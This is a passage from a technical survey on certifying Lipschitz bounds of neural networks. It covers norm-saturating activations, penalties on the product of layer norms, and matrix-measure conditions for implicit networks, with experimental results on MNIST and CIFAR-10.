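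## Activations that saturate a chosen norm

Sorting networks and distance networks keep their Lipschitz bounds tight by letting each neuron compare several inputs. In *Demystifying Lipschitz verification*, Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead use activations that act on one unit at a time and preserve the size of a small change in the chosen norm. They also add the layer product to the training loss so that training tightens the bound. The idea comes from their analysis of why layer products are loose, in which they attribute the looseness to dead neurons, biases and badly scaled weights.

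### Dead neurons and biases

A dead neuron is a unit whose activation is flat over every input it can receive. Let y = ReLU(1000x) and z = ReLU(−1000y). Since y is never negative, z is always 0, but the layer product is 1,000,000 in all three norms. Liang and Huang's example of a zero function with large layer norms works the same way. The absolute value has no flat part, so if |t| replaces ReLU(t), the same weights give z = 1,000,000 · |x|, and the layer product equals the Lipschitz constant.

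Finding dead neurons requires determining which values the earlier layers can produce, which is NP-hard. Kuang and colleagues show how to add a unit with a huge weight to any ReLU network with more than three hidden layers, so that the unit affects the output only if some hidden value enters a chosen range. The Lipschitz constant becomes arbitrarily large if the value can enter that range and otherwise stays the same. Their conclusion that every network is hard to verify is too strong, because NP-hardness is a property of a family of problems. For many individual networks, a simple interval calculation would show whether the hidden value can enter the range.

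Biases matter because they determine where each unit is steep, yet neither the layer product nor LipSDP takes them into account. Consider the sum of 2d sine units,

f(x) = sin(x + b₁) + … + sin(x + b_2d).

All the weights are 1, so the layer product is 2d in each of the three norms. If every bias is 0, the slope at x = 0 is 2d and the bound is exact. If b_i = iπ, the terms cancel in pairs because sin(x + π) = −sin(x), so f is 0 everywhere.

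The outputs of ReLU units can also cancel. For example, a network can have an even number d of units, each with input weight 1, and output weights that alternate between −1 and 1. Equal biases make the network's output 0 everywhere, while biases alternating between 1 and −1 give it a slope of −d/2 between x = −1 and x = 1. The layer product is d in both cases. A method that ignores biases has to give a bound that holds for every choice of them, so its error can grow in proportion to the width of a layer.

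For a single weight matrix followed by an activation, the layer product is exact in every p-norm if the matrix is square and invertible, because some input puts every unit at its steepest slope at once. The looseness starts when an activation sits between two weight matrices.

### Badly scaled weights

Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by c > 0 and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the function unchanged, as noted in the discussion of path-norms. However, it can make the layer product arbitrarily large or, with a good choice of c, smaller. Rescaling the second hidden unit in the example network has the following effect.

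| Factor c | Infinity-norm product | 2-norm product | 1-norm product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 8.94 | 9 |
| 2 | 10 | 5.10 | 6 |
| 3 | 12 | 6.00 | 5 |
| Exact constant | 6 | 5.10 | 5 |

The 2-norm product becomes exact at c = 2 and the 1-norm product at c = 3. The infinity-norm product never falls below K3 = 10, the path-norm from the section on absolute-value bounds.

In the infinity-norm, the best scaling of all hidden units always reduces the layer product to K3, and the all-ones calculation that gives K3 also gives this scaling. The scaling divides each hidden unit's incoming weights by the value the unit takes in that calculation and multiplies its outgoing weights by the same value. In the example, the hidden values are 4 and 2, so both rows of the first matrix sum to 1 after scaling, and the output weights become 4 and 6. For the 1-norm, the same calculation runs backwards from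 the outputs.

The 2-norm has no such shortcut, so Kuang and colleagues searched for good scales with a standard optimizer. Their ReLU network for MNIST had two hidden layers of 100 units and a layer product of 26.78. Rescaling reduced the bound to 21.94 in 31 seconds. ECLipsE, a faster layer-by-layer version of the semidefinite method LipSDP, reduced it to 17.88 in 4 minutes and 46 seconds. Rescaling achieved a little over half of ECLipsE's improvement.

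The rescaled bound also holds for activations such as tanh, even though rescaling the network's weights would change the function it computes. Each activation layer contributes a diagonal matrix of slopes to the Jacobian, and diagonal matrices commute, so the scale factors can cancel across the activation. The factors are used only to calculate the bound, and the weights are unchanged.

### The saturation condition

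A polyactivation applies several functions σ₁, …, σ_k to each unit and stacks the results, so a layer of n units has kn outputs. For example, CReLU maps x to the pair (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)). An activation layer is norm-saturating if, at almost every input, it preserves the p-norm of small changes to that input.

Suppose the input z_i of each unit changes by a small amount δ_i. The outputs of that unit change by σ₁′(z_i)δ_i, …, σ_k′(z_i)δ_i. For finite p, the p-th power of the norm of all these changes is

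Σ_i |δ_i|^p · (|σ₁′(z_i)|^p + … + |σ_k′(z_i)|^p).

Before the activation it was Σ_i |δ_i|^p. The two are equal for every δ only if the bracket is 1 for every unit, which gives the saturation condition:

|σ₁′(z)|^p + … + |σ_k′(z)|^p = 1 for almost every z.

A single activation saturates the p-norm only if its slope is 1 or −1 almost everywhere, as with the absolute value, which saturates it for every p. For a pair of activations, the condition depends on p. The pair (cos x, sin x) satisfies it for p = 2 because the squares of its slopes, −sin x and cos x, add up to 1. The pair (tanh x, x − tanh x) satisfies it for p = 1 because its slopes are never negative and add up to 1.

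The first version of the paper, from March 2026, needs correcting on two points. For the infinity-norm, it requires every slope to be 1 in absolute value, but only the largest absolute slope needs to be 1, because the largest change in a unit's outputs is |δ_i| times the largest |σ_j′(z_i)|. For example, the pair (x, ReLU(x)) preserves the infinity-norm even though the slope of ReLU is 0 when x is negative, because the first output is x itself and always changes by δ_i.

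The paper's example for the 1-norm is (x, x − tanh x), whose slopes add up to 1 + tanh² x. This sum equals 1 only at x = 0 and approaches 2 as |x| grows, so the pair violates the condition. The intended pair is probably (tanh x, x − tanh x), which is listed in the paper's tables of bounds and accuracy.

### Which norm suits which activation

A layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest value that the p-norm of the slopes (σ₁′(z), …, σ_k′(z)) takes over all z.

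| Activation | 1-norm | 2-norm | Infinity-norm | Norms it saturates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| \|x\| | 1 | 1 | 1 | all three |
| CReLU | 1 | 1 | 1 | all three |
| (x, \|x\|) | 2 | √2 | 1 | infinity-norm |
| (cos x, sin x) | √2 | 1 | 1 | 2-norm |
| (tanh x, x − tanh x) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1-norm |

An activation's Lipschitz constant compounds with depth when it is above 1. Suppose a network has ten layers with the activation (x, |x|), and the weight matrix after each one selects |x| with weight 1 and ignores x. The network computes |x|, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is also 1 in the infinity-norm, but it is 32 in the 2-norm and 1,024 in the 1-norm. Ten layers of (cos x, sin x) multiply the 1-norm product by 32 and leave the other two unchanged.

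Dividing the outputs of (x, |x|) by 2 would make the pair saturate the 1-norm. But a layer that used only one of the two outputs would then halve the signal, and ten such layers would reduce it to less than a thousandth of its original size.

An activation that applies a pair of functions to each input can lead to a loose bound even if its Lipschitz constant is 1 in every norm, because it doubles the number of columns in the next weight matrix. Each row then has twice as many entries, so the largest absolute row sum, which is the infinity-norm, tends to grow. The 1-norm is the largest absolute column sum, and it need not grow because the columns stay the same length.

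The table illustrates the effect for one unit x with an output a·σ₁(x) + b·σ₂(x) by comparing the true largest slope with the layer product in each norm.

| Pair | True largest slope | 1-norm product | 2-norm product | Infinity-norm product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CReLU | max(\|a\|, \|b\|) | max(\|a\|, \|b\|) | √(a² + b²) | \|a\| + \|b\| |
| (cos x, sin x) | √(a² + b²) | √2 · max(\|a\|, \|b\|) | √(a² + b²) | \|a\| + \|b\| |
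| (x, \|x\|) | \|a\| + \|b\| | 2 · max(\|a\|, \|b\|) | √2 · √(a² + b²) | \|a\| + \|b\| |

CReLU gives an exact bound for all weights only in the 1-norm, (cos x, sin x) only in the 2-norm, and (x, |x|) only in the infinity-norm. The pair (tanh x, x − tanh x) behaves like CReLU. Although CReLU also saturates the infinity-norm, its bound in that norm is not always exact. With output weights a = b = 1, CReLU computes |x|, which has Lipschitz constant 1, but the infinity-norm product is 2.

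The example network benefits from using (x, |x|) in the infinity-norm. Since ReLU(t) = (t + |t|)/2, its function is

f(x) = −½ x₁ + (5/2) x₂ + |x₁ + x₂| + (3/2) |−x₁ + x₂|.

Let the hidden units be x₁, x₂, (x₁ + x₂)/2 and (−x₁ + x₂)/2, so that the absolute values in each row of the first matrix sum to at most 1. The output layer applies weights −½ and 5/2 to the first two units, and weights 2 and 3 to the absolute values of the other two. The layer product is 8, which equals K4, the tightest of the absolute-value bounds. The best scaling of the ReLU version gives 10.

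### Penalizing the layer product

The other half of the method is to minimize

training loss + λ · (product of the layers' induced norms),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Most networks have many weight settings that compute nearly the same function, so training can often reduce the layer product without much effect on the predictions.

A network without activations shows how this tightens the bound. Suppose square matrices W₁, …, W_L must multiply to the identity, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. Kuang and colleagues prove that the product of their 2-norms is smallest, and equal to 1, exactly when each matrix is a multiple of an orthogonal matrix. If the product is 1, then

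1 ≥ ‖W_L‖₂ · ‖W_{L−1} … W₁‖₂ = ‖W_L‖₂ · ‖W_L⁻¹‖₂,

because the other matrices multiply to the inverse of W_L. The right-hand side is the ratio of the largest singular value of W_L to its smallest, so all the singular values must be equal. The same argument then applies to the remaining matrices.

Earlier work also controlled or penalized the layer product. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) limits it during training and notes that it is a dominant term in several theoretical bounds on how well a network generalizes. NVIDIA researchers penalized an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of networks that represent three-dimensional shapes, so that one shape changes smoothly into another. *Multiplicative Regularization Generalizes Better Than Additive Regularization*, by Dubach, Abdallah and Poggio, compares penalties on products and on sums in convolutional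 classifiers. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson observed in 2021 that the bound tightens when training optimizes it. The newer part of the 2026 work is matching the activation to the norm in the penalty.

### Results in the 2-norm

The first version of the paper tests the method on Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers with four measurements each, and on MNIST. On MNIST, training with the penalty gave a 2-norm layer product of 5.69. A numerical search showed that the true Lipschitz constant was at least 5.18, so the layer product overestimates it by at most 10 per cent.

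Most of this tightness seems to come from the penalty rather than the activation. In a comparison of penalized networks, the absolute-value network had an upper bound of 5.00 and a lower bound of 4.91, a ratio of 1.02. The ReLU network, whose activation saturates no norm, had bounds of 6.37 and 5.88, a ratio of 1.08. The absolute-value network was also slightly more accurate, at 98.34 per cent compared with 98.25 per cent.

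The form of the penalty matters more. Ordinary weight decay, which penalizes the sum of all squared weights, gave an upper bound of 35.97 and a lower bound of 18.10. An earlier method by Yoshida and Miyato, which penalizes the sum of the layers' spectral norms rather than their product, gave 11.19 and 9.21. Kuang and colleagues consider the difference between this method and their own small enough to depend on tuning. Penalizing the sum and penalizing the product favour similar networks. With ReLU or the absolute value, one layer can be scaled up and another scaled down by the same factor without changing the function. For a given product, the sum of squared norms is smallest when all the layers have the same norm, and reducing that smallest sum also reduces the product.

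They also compared an absolute-value network with a ReLU network whose weights satisfy a semidefinite constraint by design, fixing the same 2-norm bound for both. The absolute-value network classified 98.46 per cent of test images correctly and the ReLU network 97.78 per cent. They concluded that the semidefinite constraint is more restrictive than a limit on the layer product. But for a given ReLU network, the semidefinite constraint is less restrictive, because the LipSDP bound never exceeds the layer product. The absolute-value network's higher accuracy must therefore come from the absolute value or from easier training.

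### Results in the 1-norm and the infinity-norm

Training was faster with a 1-norm or infinity-norm penalty than with a 2-norm penalty, because the gradient of the penalized loss took a quarter to a fifth as long to compute. The infinity-norm penalty was λ times the layer product, divided by the square root of the number of inputs. The 1-norm penalty used the number of outputs instead. These square roots are the factors for converting a 2-norm bound to each norm, so dividing by them makes penalties with the same λ roughly comparable.

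The next table gives averages over repeated MNIST runs. The lower bound comes from a numerical search, and the test loss is the average cross-entropy.

| Norm and activation | λ | Layer product | Lower bound | Ratio | Test loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity, (x, \|x\|) | 0 | 35,988 | 301 | 120 | 0.088 | 98.26% |
| Infinity, (x, \|x\|) | 0.01 | 150.4 | 45.6 | 3.3 | 0.063 | 98.11% |
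| Infinity, \|x\| | 0 | 20,649 | 248 | 83 | 0.091 | 98.29% |
| Infinity, \|x\| | 0.01 | 152.4 | 45.0 | 3.4 | 0.061 | 98.22% |
| 1-norm, \|x\| | 0 | 1,405 | 21.5 | 65 | 0.094 | at least 98.2% |
| 1-norm, \|x\| | 0.01 | 8.35 | 3.76 | 2.2 | 0.053 | at least 98.2% |
| 1-norm, (tanh x, x − tanh x) | 0 | 3,810 | 25.3 | 151 | 0.088 | 98.30% |
| 1-norm, (tanh x, x − tanh x) | 0.01 | 8.02 | 3.67 | 2.2 | 0.052 | 98.27% |

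The penalty reduced the layer product by a factor of 135 to 475, but the lower bound fell only by a factor of five to seven. If the search comes reasonably close to the true constants, most of the reduction reflects a tighter bound rather than a less sensitive network. The activation again makes little difference once the penalty is on. The paper reports better generalization, but only the test loss improved, while accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly.

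The ratios in the 1-norm and the infinity-norm are not close to the 2-norm's ratio of 1.10. Some of the gap may be due to the search, which can miss the steepest region.

Training directly for the infinity-norm also gained surprisingly little. MNIST has 784 inputs, so the 2-norm network's bound of 5.69 implies L_∞ ≤ 28 · 5.69 ≈ 159, only about 5 per cent above the bounds from direct training. Converting the certified radius loses less than converting the constant. For the same margin, the 2-norm network then certifies an infinity-norm radius about a third larger than the directly trained networks do. The networks' margins may differ, so this is not a full comparison.

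The experiments measured robustness with projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly moves the input in the direction that increases the loss. The next table shows the penalized networks' error under this attack, followed by their certified error, the percentage of images for which the bound does not guarantee a correct prediction. Each radius is measured in the same norm as the penalty.

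| Radius | Infinity, (x, \|x\|) | Infinity, \|x\| | 1-norm, \|x\| | 1-norm, (tanh x, x − tanh x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 95.3 / 100 | 93.6 / 100 | 2.00 / 42.9 | 1.95 / 37.8 |
| 1/4 | 43.4 / 100 | 39.0 / 100 | 1.88 / 10.0 | 1.83 / 9.0 |
| 1/8 | 10.6 / 100 | 9.7 / 100 | 1.81 / 4.3 | 1.79 / 4.0 |
| 1/16 | 4.6 / 99.97 | 4.5 / 99.98 | 1.78 / 2.8 | 1.76 / 2.7 |
| 1/32 | 3.0 / 80.9 | 2.8 / 83.1 | 1.77 / 2.2 | 1.75 / 2.1 |

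Without the penalty, the certified error was 100 per cent at every radius in both norms. The penalty also made the networks more resistant to the infinity-norm attacks. At a radius of 1/4, it reduced the error from 78.4 to 43.4 per cent with (x, |x|) and from 73.1 to 39.0 per cent with |x|.

The 1-norm attacks had almost no effect, with or without the penalty. The certificates are good at these radii, but the radii are small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the largest radius allows only half the change needed to switch one pixel from black to white.

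The infinity-norm certificates are weak. At a radius of 1/32, or about 0.03, the bound guarantees a correct prediction for fewer than 20 per cent of images, while the distance networks of the previous section certified about 93 per cent at a radius of 0.3. Those networks were trained for certified accuracy at that radius, whereas the penalty here only limits the Lipschitz constant.

### Equal rows and equal columns

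Training with the infinity-norm penalty made the absolute row sums within each weight matrix more nearly equal, and training with the 1-norm penalty did the same for the column sums. The infinity-norm of a matrix depends only on its largest row sum. If a unit's row sum is below the maximum, its incoming weights can grow without raising the norm, and its outgoing weights can shrink to compensate, which may lower the norm of the next matrix. Enlarging every smaller row until its sum reaches the maximum can therefore reduce the penalty.

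In the 1-norm, the same exchange is reversed. Each column of a weight matrix contains one unit's outgoing weights, and the matrix's norm is its largest absolute column sum. A unit with a smaller sum can increase its outgoing weights without raising the norm and reduce its incoming weights, which lowers entries in the previous matrix.

The rescaled example network shows both patterns. The best factor for the infinity-norm, c = 2, gives each row of the first matrix an absolute sum of 4. The best factor for the 1-norm, c = 3, sets both output weights to 1.

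A network can also have equal rows by design. *Hidden Synergy* (Biswas, 2024) proposes PSiLON Net, in which every weight vector in a layer has the same 1-norm, a learned number. The all-ones calculation for K3 then multiplies every unit's value by that number at each layer. For a network with one output, the path-norm is therefore the product of these numbers across the layers, which equals the infinity-norm layer product.

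Even when every row has the same absolute sum, the product of the layers' infinity-norms can exceed the true Lipschitz constant, because terms of opposite sign can cancel when the layers are composed. For example, each row of the matrix ((1, 1), (1, −1)) has an absolute sum of 2, so applying the matrix twice gives an infinity-norm product of 4. The true constant is 2, because the two applications together double every vector. The 2-norm product is also 2, because the matrix is √2 times an orthogonal matrix.

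The argument for the linear network works in any p-norm, but it applies to all multiples of orthogonal matrices in the 2-norm and only to multiples of signed permutation matrices in the 1-norm and the infinity-norm. This may explain why the ratio of the bounds is so much better in the 2-norm.

Zhang and colleagues proved a limit for elementwise activations on Boolean functions. In the infinity-norm, this limit also applies to polyactivations, because a polyactivation's outputs match those of separate units with identical incoming weights, and repeating a row does not change a matrix's infinity-norm. Even an activation that saturates the infinity-norm well cannot replace the comparisons between units that sorting and distance neurons make.

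### Sine, cosine and a learned norm

The revised version of the paper, from November 2026, analyses only the 2-norm and norms derived from it. It replaces the choice of activations with a single design, the quadrature network, whose hidden layers compute

A Λ cos(Λ⁻¹ y) + B Λ sin(Λ⁻¹ y).

Here y is the layer's input, A and B are weight matrices, and Λ is a diagonal matrix of positive scales. The sine-cosine pair preserves the 2-norm of small changes for any Λ, so the Lipschitz bound is the product of the 2-norms of the first weight matrix and each later matrix (A, B).

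The hidden layers have no biases, because different weights on the sine and the cosine can shift the wave instead. This also exposes the cancellation in the earlier example. The sum of 2d shifted sines equals

(Σ cos b_i) · sin x + (Σ sin b_i) · cos x.

Both sums are zero when b_i = iπ. Writing the function with one sine and one cosine gives output weights of zero, so the layer product of this form is also zero.

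Kuang and colleagues compared this design with four kinds of ReLU layer that satisfy semidefinite constraints by construction. The quadrature network had the lowest training loss on MNIST at seven of ten limits on L_2 between 10 and 100. Convex Potential Layers, one of the four ReLU designs, had the lowest training loss at the three tightest limits. Test accuracy was between 98.05 and 98.79 per cent for every method and limit, so the lower training loss had little practical benefit on this dataset.

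The activation mattered more here than in the first version. A ReLU network with the same adjustable penalty had six times the training loss of the quadrature network at a limit of 10 and twelve times at 27.8, but less than twice at 100.

A second experiment used autoencoders, which compress an image into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. Each had a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in its own norm ‖U⁻¹x‖₂, where U is a learned triangular matrix. The quadrature network's reconstruction error on the training images was 12 to 24 per cent below that of principal component analysis, the standard linear method. The other networks improved on it only slightly, if at all.

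This experiment does not confirm the paper's claim that its bounds are "provably and practically tight". The certified constants were between 0.97 and 0.99, while the numerical search, which may have missed steeper regions, found values of only 0.52 to 0.76.

A Lipschitz constant of 1 in the learned norm also gives a weaker guarantee in the ordinary 2-norm. There the bound is larger by a factor of ‖U‖₂ · ‖U⁻¹‖₂, which training does not limit, so a certificate from such a network is meaningful only together with the matrix U.

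## Implicit networks and the infinity-norm condition for stability

The networks so far pass their input through a fixed sequence of layers. An implicit network has a single layer that feeds back into itself. Its hidden state x solves

x = φ(Ax + Bu + b),

where u is the input, b is a vector of biases and φ acts on each unit separately. The output is Cx plus a constant. Feedforward networks are the special case in which the connections in A form no loops. Training differentiates the equation at its solution, so it doesn't need to store the results of many intermediate layers.

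The equation may have no solution, or several. With one unit, x = ReLU(2x + u) has the solutions 0 and 1 when u = −1, and none when u = 1. The designer of an implicit network therefore has to guarantee a unique solution for every input. A robustness certificate also requires a bound on how far that solution moves when u changes.

If the induced norm of A is below 1, the right-hand side brings any two states closer together, and Banach's fixed-point theorem gives exactly one solution. But this condition excludes many networks that also have exactly one solution. For example, x = ReLU(−5x + u) has the single solution x = u/6 for positive u and x = 0 otherwise, although |−5| is above 1. *Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions* (Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues, 2021) replaces the norm with a quantity that takes the sign of such self-connections into account.

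### The matrix measure

The matrix measure of A is the rate at which the norm of I + hA grows as h increases from zero:

μ(A) = lim (‖I + hA‖ − 1)/h.

In the infinity-norm, row i of I + hA has the absolute sum |1 + h·a_ii| + h Σ_{j≠i} |a_ij|. For small h the first term is positive, so its absolute value signs can go, and

μ_∞(A) = max over i of (a_ii + Σ_{j≠i} |a_ij|).

The infinity-norm measure μ_∞(A) is the largest absolute row sum, except that the diagonal entry keeps its sign. The 1-norm version uses columns instead, and μ_2(A) is the largest eigenvalue of (A + Aᵀ)/2. A measure never exceeds the corresponding norm, and it can be negative, as with the single weight −5, whose measure is −5.

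Jafarpour and colleagues prove that the equation has a unique solution if μ_∞(A) < 1 and the slopes of φ lie between 0 and 1, as they do for ReLU. The proof uses an averaged update,

x ← (1 − α)x + αφ(Ax + Bu + b),

which has the same fixed points as the original equation. Let d be the difference between two states. The activation multiplies coordinate i of a difference by some θ_i between 0 and 1, so the update turns d_i into

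(1 − α + αθ_i a_ii) d_i + αθ_i Σ_{j≠i} a_ij d_j.

If α is at most 1/(1 + s), where −s is the most negative diagonal entry (or s = 0 if no diagonal entry is negative), the coefficient of d_i is never negative. The absolute values of the coefficients then add up to at most 1 − α(1 − μ₊), where μ₊ is the larger of μ_∞(A) and 0. This bound is below 1, so the update is a contraction in the infinity-norm, and repeating it converges to the unique solution.

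For x = ReLU(−5x + 6), the original update starting from 6 alternates between 0 and 6. The averaged update with α = 1/6 gives 5, then 4.17, and reaches the exact solution, 1, after ten steps. Its guaranteed contraction factor is 5/6, so 13 steps always reduce the error at least tenfold. A more general theorem in the same paper holds for any norm, but here it guarantees a tenfold reduction only after about 360 steps.

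The restriction on slopes is essential. The absolute value worked in the previous section, but here x = |−5x + 1| has two solutions, 1/6 and 1/4, because a negative slope turns the inhibition into positive feedback.

### How far the solution moves

Suppose the input changes by δ and the solution by d. Choose the coordinate i where |d_i| is largest, and assume d_i > 0 (otherwise flip all the signs). Since θ_i is at most 1, d_i is at most the change in what enters the unit:

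d_i ≤ (Ad)_i + (Bδ)_i ≤ μ_∞(A) · d_i + ‖B‖∞ ‖δ‖∞.

The second step holds because no other coordinate of d is larger than d_i. Rearranging and multiplying by the norm of the output matrix gives

L_∞ ≤ ‖C‖∞ ‖B‖∞ / (1 − μ_∞(A)).

The bound that Jafarpour and colleagues published uses μ₊ instead of μ_∞(A), so a negative measure does not lower it. For x = ReLU(−5x + u), their bound is 1, whereas the formula above gives the true sensitivity, 1/6.

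The example network without feedback has A = 0, B = W1 and C = W2, and both formulas give its infinity-norm layer product, 16. Adding self-feedback with weight −1 to each hidden unit halves the unit's value, because the solution of x = ReLU(−x + z) is x = ReLU(z)/2. The true L_∞ falls from 6 to 3. The published bound stays at 16, and the bound with the negative measure is 8.

### Weighted norms

A feedforward network always has a unique hidden state, but it can still fail the condition μ_∞(A) < 1. For example, if x₁ = ReLU(u) and x₂ = ReLU(3x₁), the second row of A has entries 3 and 0, so μ_∞(A) = 3.

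Jafarpour and colleagues therefore also allow weighted infinity-norms, max |x_i|/η_i with positive weights η_i. The measure becomes

max over i of (a_ii + Σ_{j≠i} |a_ij| η_j/η_i).

Choosing η = (1, 6) reduces the measure in the two-unit example to 0.5. For ReLU, this has the same effect as rescaling the hidden units, which reduced the layer product in the section on absolute-value bounds.

Let M be A with each off-diagonal entry replaced by its absolute value. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, some choice of weights brings the measure below 1 exactly when every eigenvalue of M has a real part below 1. M and its transpose have the same eigenvalues, so the 1-norm with suitable weights allows exactly the same matrices. The choice between the 1-norm and the infinity-norm therefore affects the sensitivity bound but not which networks satisfy the condition.

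Weights can leave the sensitivity bound loose. In the two-unit example, even the best weights give L_∞ ≤ 12, but the true value is 3. Applying the argument above to every coordinate, instead of only the largest, avoids choosing weights:

L_∞ ≤ ‖ |C| (I − M)⁻¹ |B| ‖∞.

This gives 3 for the two units and 5 for the example network with self-inhibition. It is never larger than the weighted bound, and for a feedforward network it equals the path-norm K3.

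*Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) uses the related matrix (I − |A|)⁻¹ to bound a controller's response to its measurements. Its condition, that the largest eigenvalue of |A| is below 1, goes back to work by El Ghaoui and colleagues. This condition uses the absolute values of the diagonal entries too, so it excludes the weight −5.

### Comparison with monotone equilibrium networks

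*Monotone operator equilibrium networks* (Winston and Kolter, 2020) had already used a similar condition in the 2-norm, μ_2(A) < 1. Since each θ_i lies between 0 and 1, the dot product of d with Ad + Bδ is at least ‖d‖₂². This gives the bound L_2 ≤ ‖C‖₂ ‖B‖₂ / (1 − μ_2(A)).

The following matrices show how the conditions differ. An entry below 1 means the condition allows the matrix. The "best weights" column gives the limit that the weighted infinity-norm measure can approach.

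| A | ‖A‖∞ | μ_∞(A) | μ_∞ with best weights | μ_2(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−5) | 5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| ((0, 0), (3, 0)) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| ((0, 0), (10, −10)) | 20 | 0 | 0 | 2.07 |
| ((0, 4), (−4, 0)) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Without weights, neither measure condition is stricter than the other. The third matrix satisfies only the infinity-norm condition, and the fourth satisfies only the 2-norm condition. But the 2-norm can also have weights, as Revay, Wang and Manchester show in *Lipschitz Bounded Equilibrium Networks* (2020). With a suitable weight for each unit, the 2-norm condition allows every matrix that a weighted infinity-norm condition allows. If η are the weights for the infinity-norm and ζ those for the 1-norm, the weights ζ_i/η_i work for the 2-norm. The weighted 2-norm condition also allows others, such as the fourth matrix.

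In that matrix, the second unit excites the first and the first inhibits the second. The infinity-norm measure adds the sizes of the two connections, while in the 2-norm they cancel. The exclusion has little to do with robustness, because with B equal to the identity, the hidden state changes by at most 1 in the infinity-norm when the input changes by 1, whichever units are on.

The difference between the 2-norm and infinity-norm conditions grows with width. Suppose A has n units and independent Gaussian entries with variance 1/n. Its typical absolute row sum is about 0.8√n, while μ_2(A) is about 1.4 at any width. With 100 units, the 2-norm condition requires about 0.4 of extra self-inhibition per unit, while the unweighted infinity-norm condition requires about 7. The infinity-norm condition therefore suits networks in which each unit has few or weak connections, or strong self-inhibition.

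Its advantage is simplicity. Checking it means adding up rows, whereas μ_2 requires an eigenvalue. It is also easy to build into training. For any square matrix T, set

A = T − diag(row sums of |T|) + γI.

Then μ_∞(A) ≤ γ, and every matrix that satisfies this bound can be written this way, so gradient descent can adjust T without constraints. The formula also preserves the structure of a circular convolution. The corresponding formula for monotone networks, A = γI − WᵀW − Z + Zᵀ, also needs no constraints but involves a matrix product.

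### Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Jafarpour and colleagues compared three implicit networks with 100 ReLU units on MNIST, each with a different limit on A. The infinity-norm conditions used equal weights. The accuracies are averages over five runs.

| Limit on A | Test accuracy | Training time per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| ‖A‖∞ ≤ 0.95 | 97.21% | 5.8 s |
| μ_∞(A) ≤ 0.95 | 97.72% | 9.8 s |
| μ_2(A) ≤ 0.95 | 97.62% | 9.5 s |

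Replacing the norm with the measure improved accuracy by half a percentage point. The two measures differed by only 0.1 points, and the simpler infinity-norm formula saved no time at this size.

With μ limited to 0.95, the factor 1/(1 − μ) in the Lipschitz bound can reach 20. Adding the infinity-norm bound to the training loss, with a coefficient of 10⁻⁵, reduced the bound by two orders of magnitude. The penalized network was more robust than the unpenalized one to an attack that moves every pixel towards its inverted value, but less robust to random noise and the fast gradient sign method. The penalty helped against the gradient attack only with coefficients of about 0.003 and above, which also lowered accuracy somewhat. Much of the initial reduction in the bound probably came from removing slack, as with the layer-product penalty in the previous section.

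On CIFAR-10, a convolutional infinity-norm network, with μ_∞(A) ≤ 0, classified 39 per cent of images correctly under the fast gradient sign method at an infinity-norm radius of 0.1. A convolutional monotone network, with μ_2(A) ≤ 0, classified 35 per cent correctly. A penalized infinity-norm network had only 66 per cent accuracy on unaltered images, but at a radius of 0.15 its accuracy was 29 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for the monotone network.

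The infinity-norm network also had better certificates. But for the monotone network, Jafarpour and colleagues converted a 2-norm Lipschitz bound rather than the certified radius, which made that network's certificates smaller by a factor of √2.

In *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification*, Chen, Magron and colleagues (2021) bound the Lipschitz constant of a trained monotone network directly in any p-norm, without converting from the 2-norm. They write the ReLU equation x = ReLU(z) as the polynomial conditions x(x − z) = 0, x ≥ z and x ≥ 0, then relax the problem to a semidefinite program. They report that monotone networks are much less robust to infinity-norm changes than to 2-norm changes, although some gap between the two norms is unavoidable for any classifier.

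### Contraction over time

The matrix measure comes from the study of differential equations. If a state follows dx/dt = f(x) and the measure of the Jacobian of f is never positive, two trajectories never move apart in the corresponding norm. An implicit network's hidden state is the resting point of

dx/dt = −x + φ(Ax + Bu + b),

and if μ_∞(A) < 1, all trajectories of this system approach each other exponentially in the infinity-norm.

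Winston and Kolter's networks are based on the theory of monotone operators. Davydov, Jafarpour and colleagues, from the same group as the 2021 paper, extended this theory to the 1-norm and the infinity-norm. Their *Non-Euclidean Monotone Operator Theory with Applications to Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022) replaces the inner product with the matrix measure and shows that many of the classical results still hold. It also splits the equilibrium problem into simpler steps, which speeds up convergence. *Non-Euclidean Monotone Operator Theory and Applications* (2023) develops this work further.

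Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Incremental stability in p=1 and p=∞*, use the measure to train differential equations that are stable by design. They prove that a Lipschitz f satisfies the condition in the 1-norm or the infinity-norm exactly when

f(x) = −γx + g(x), with L_p(g) ≤ γ.

For a large enough γ, the Jacobian of f(x) + γx has no negative diagonal entries, so its measure equals its norm. Any network with a known Lipschitz bound can therefore serve as g. One test used absolute-value activations and the infinity-norm to learn a simulated model of how four people influence one another's opinions, and the trained system reproduced the model's overall behaviour.

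They also calculate which linear systems fail the condition in these norms. A diagonalizable two-dimensional system with eigenvalues α ± βi satisfies it in a 1-norm or infinity-norm weighted by some invertible matrix exactly when |β| ≤ −α. The 2-norm requires only that α ≤ 0. A lightly damped spring, whose eigenvalues might be −0.1 ± i, is therefore stable but fails the condition in every weighted 1-norm and infinity-norm. Kuang and Lin suggest that this is why the literature has so few physical examples of contraction in those norms.

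With A = ((0, 4), (−4, 0)) and both units on, the differential equation for the hidden state has eigenvalues −1 ± 4i, so it fails too. Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026) prove in *Contracting Neural Networks* that no weighted 2-norm makes the system contract for all activation patterns. In the 2-norm, then, a unique solution doesn't guarantee contraction towards it, while a single infinity-norm condition guarantees both uniqueness and contraction.

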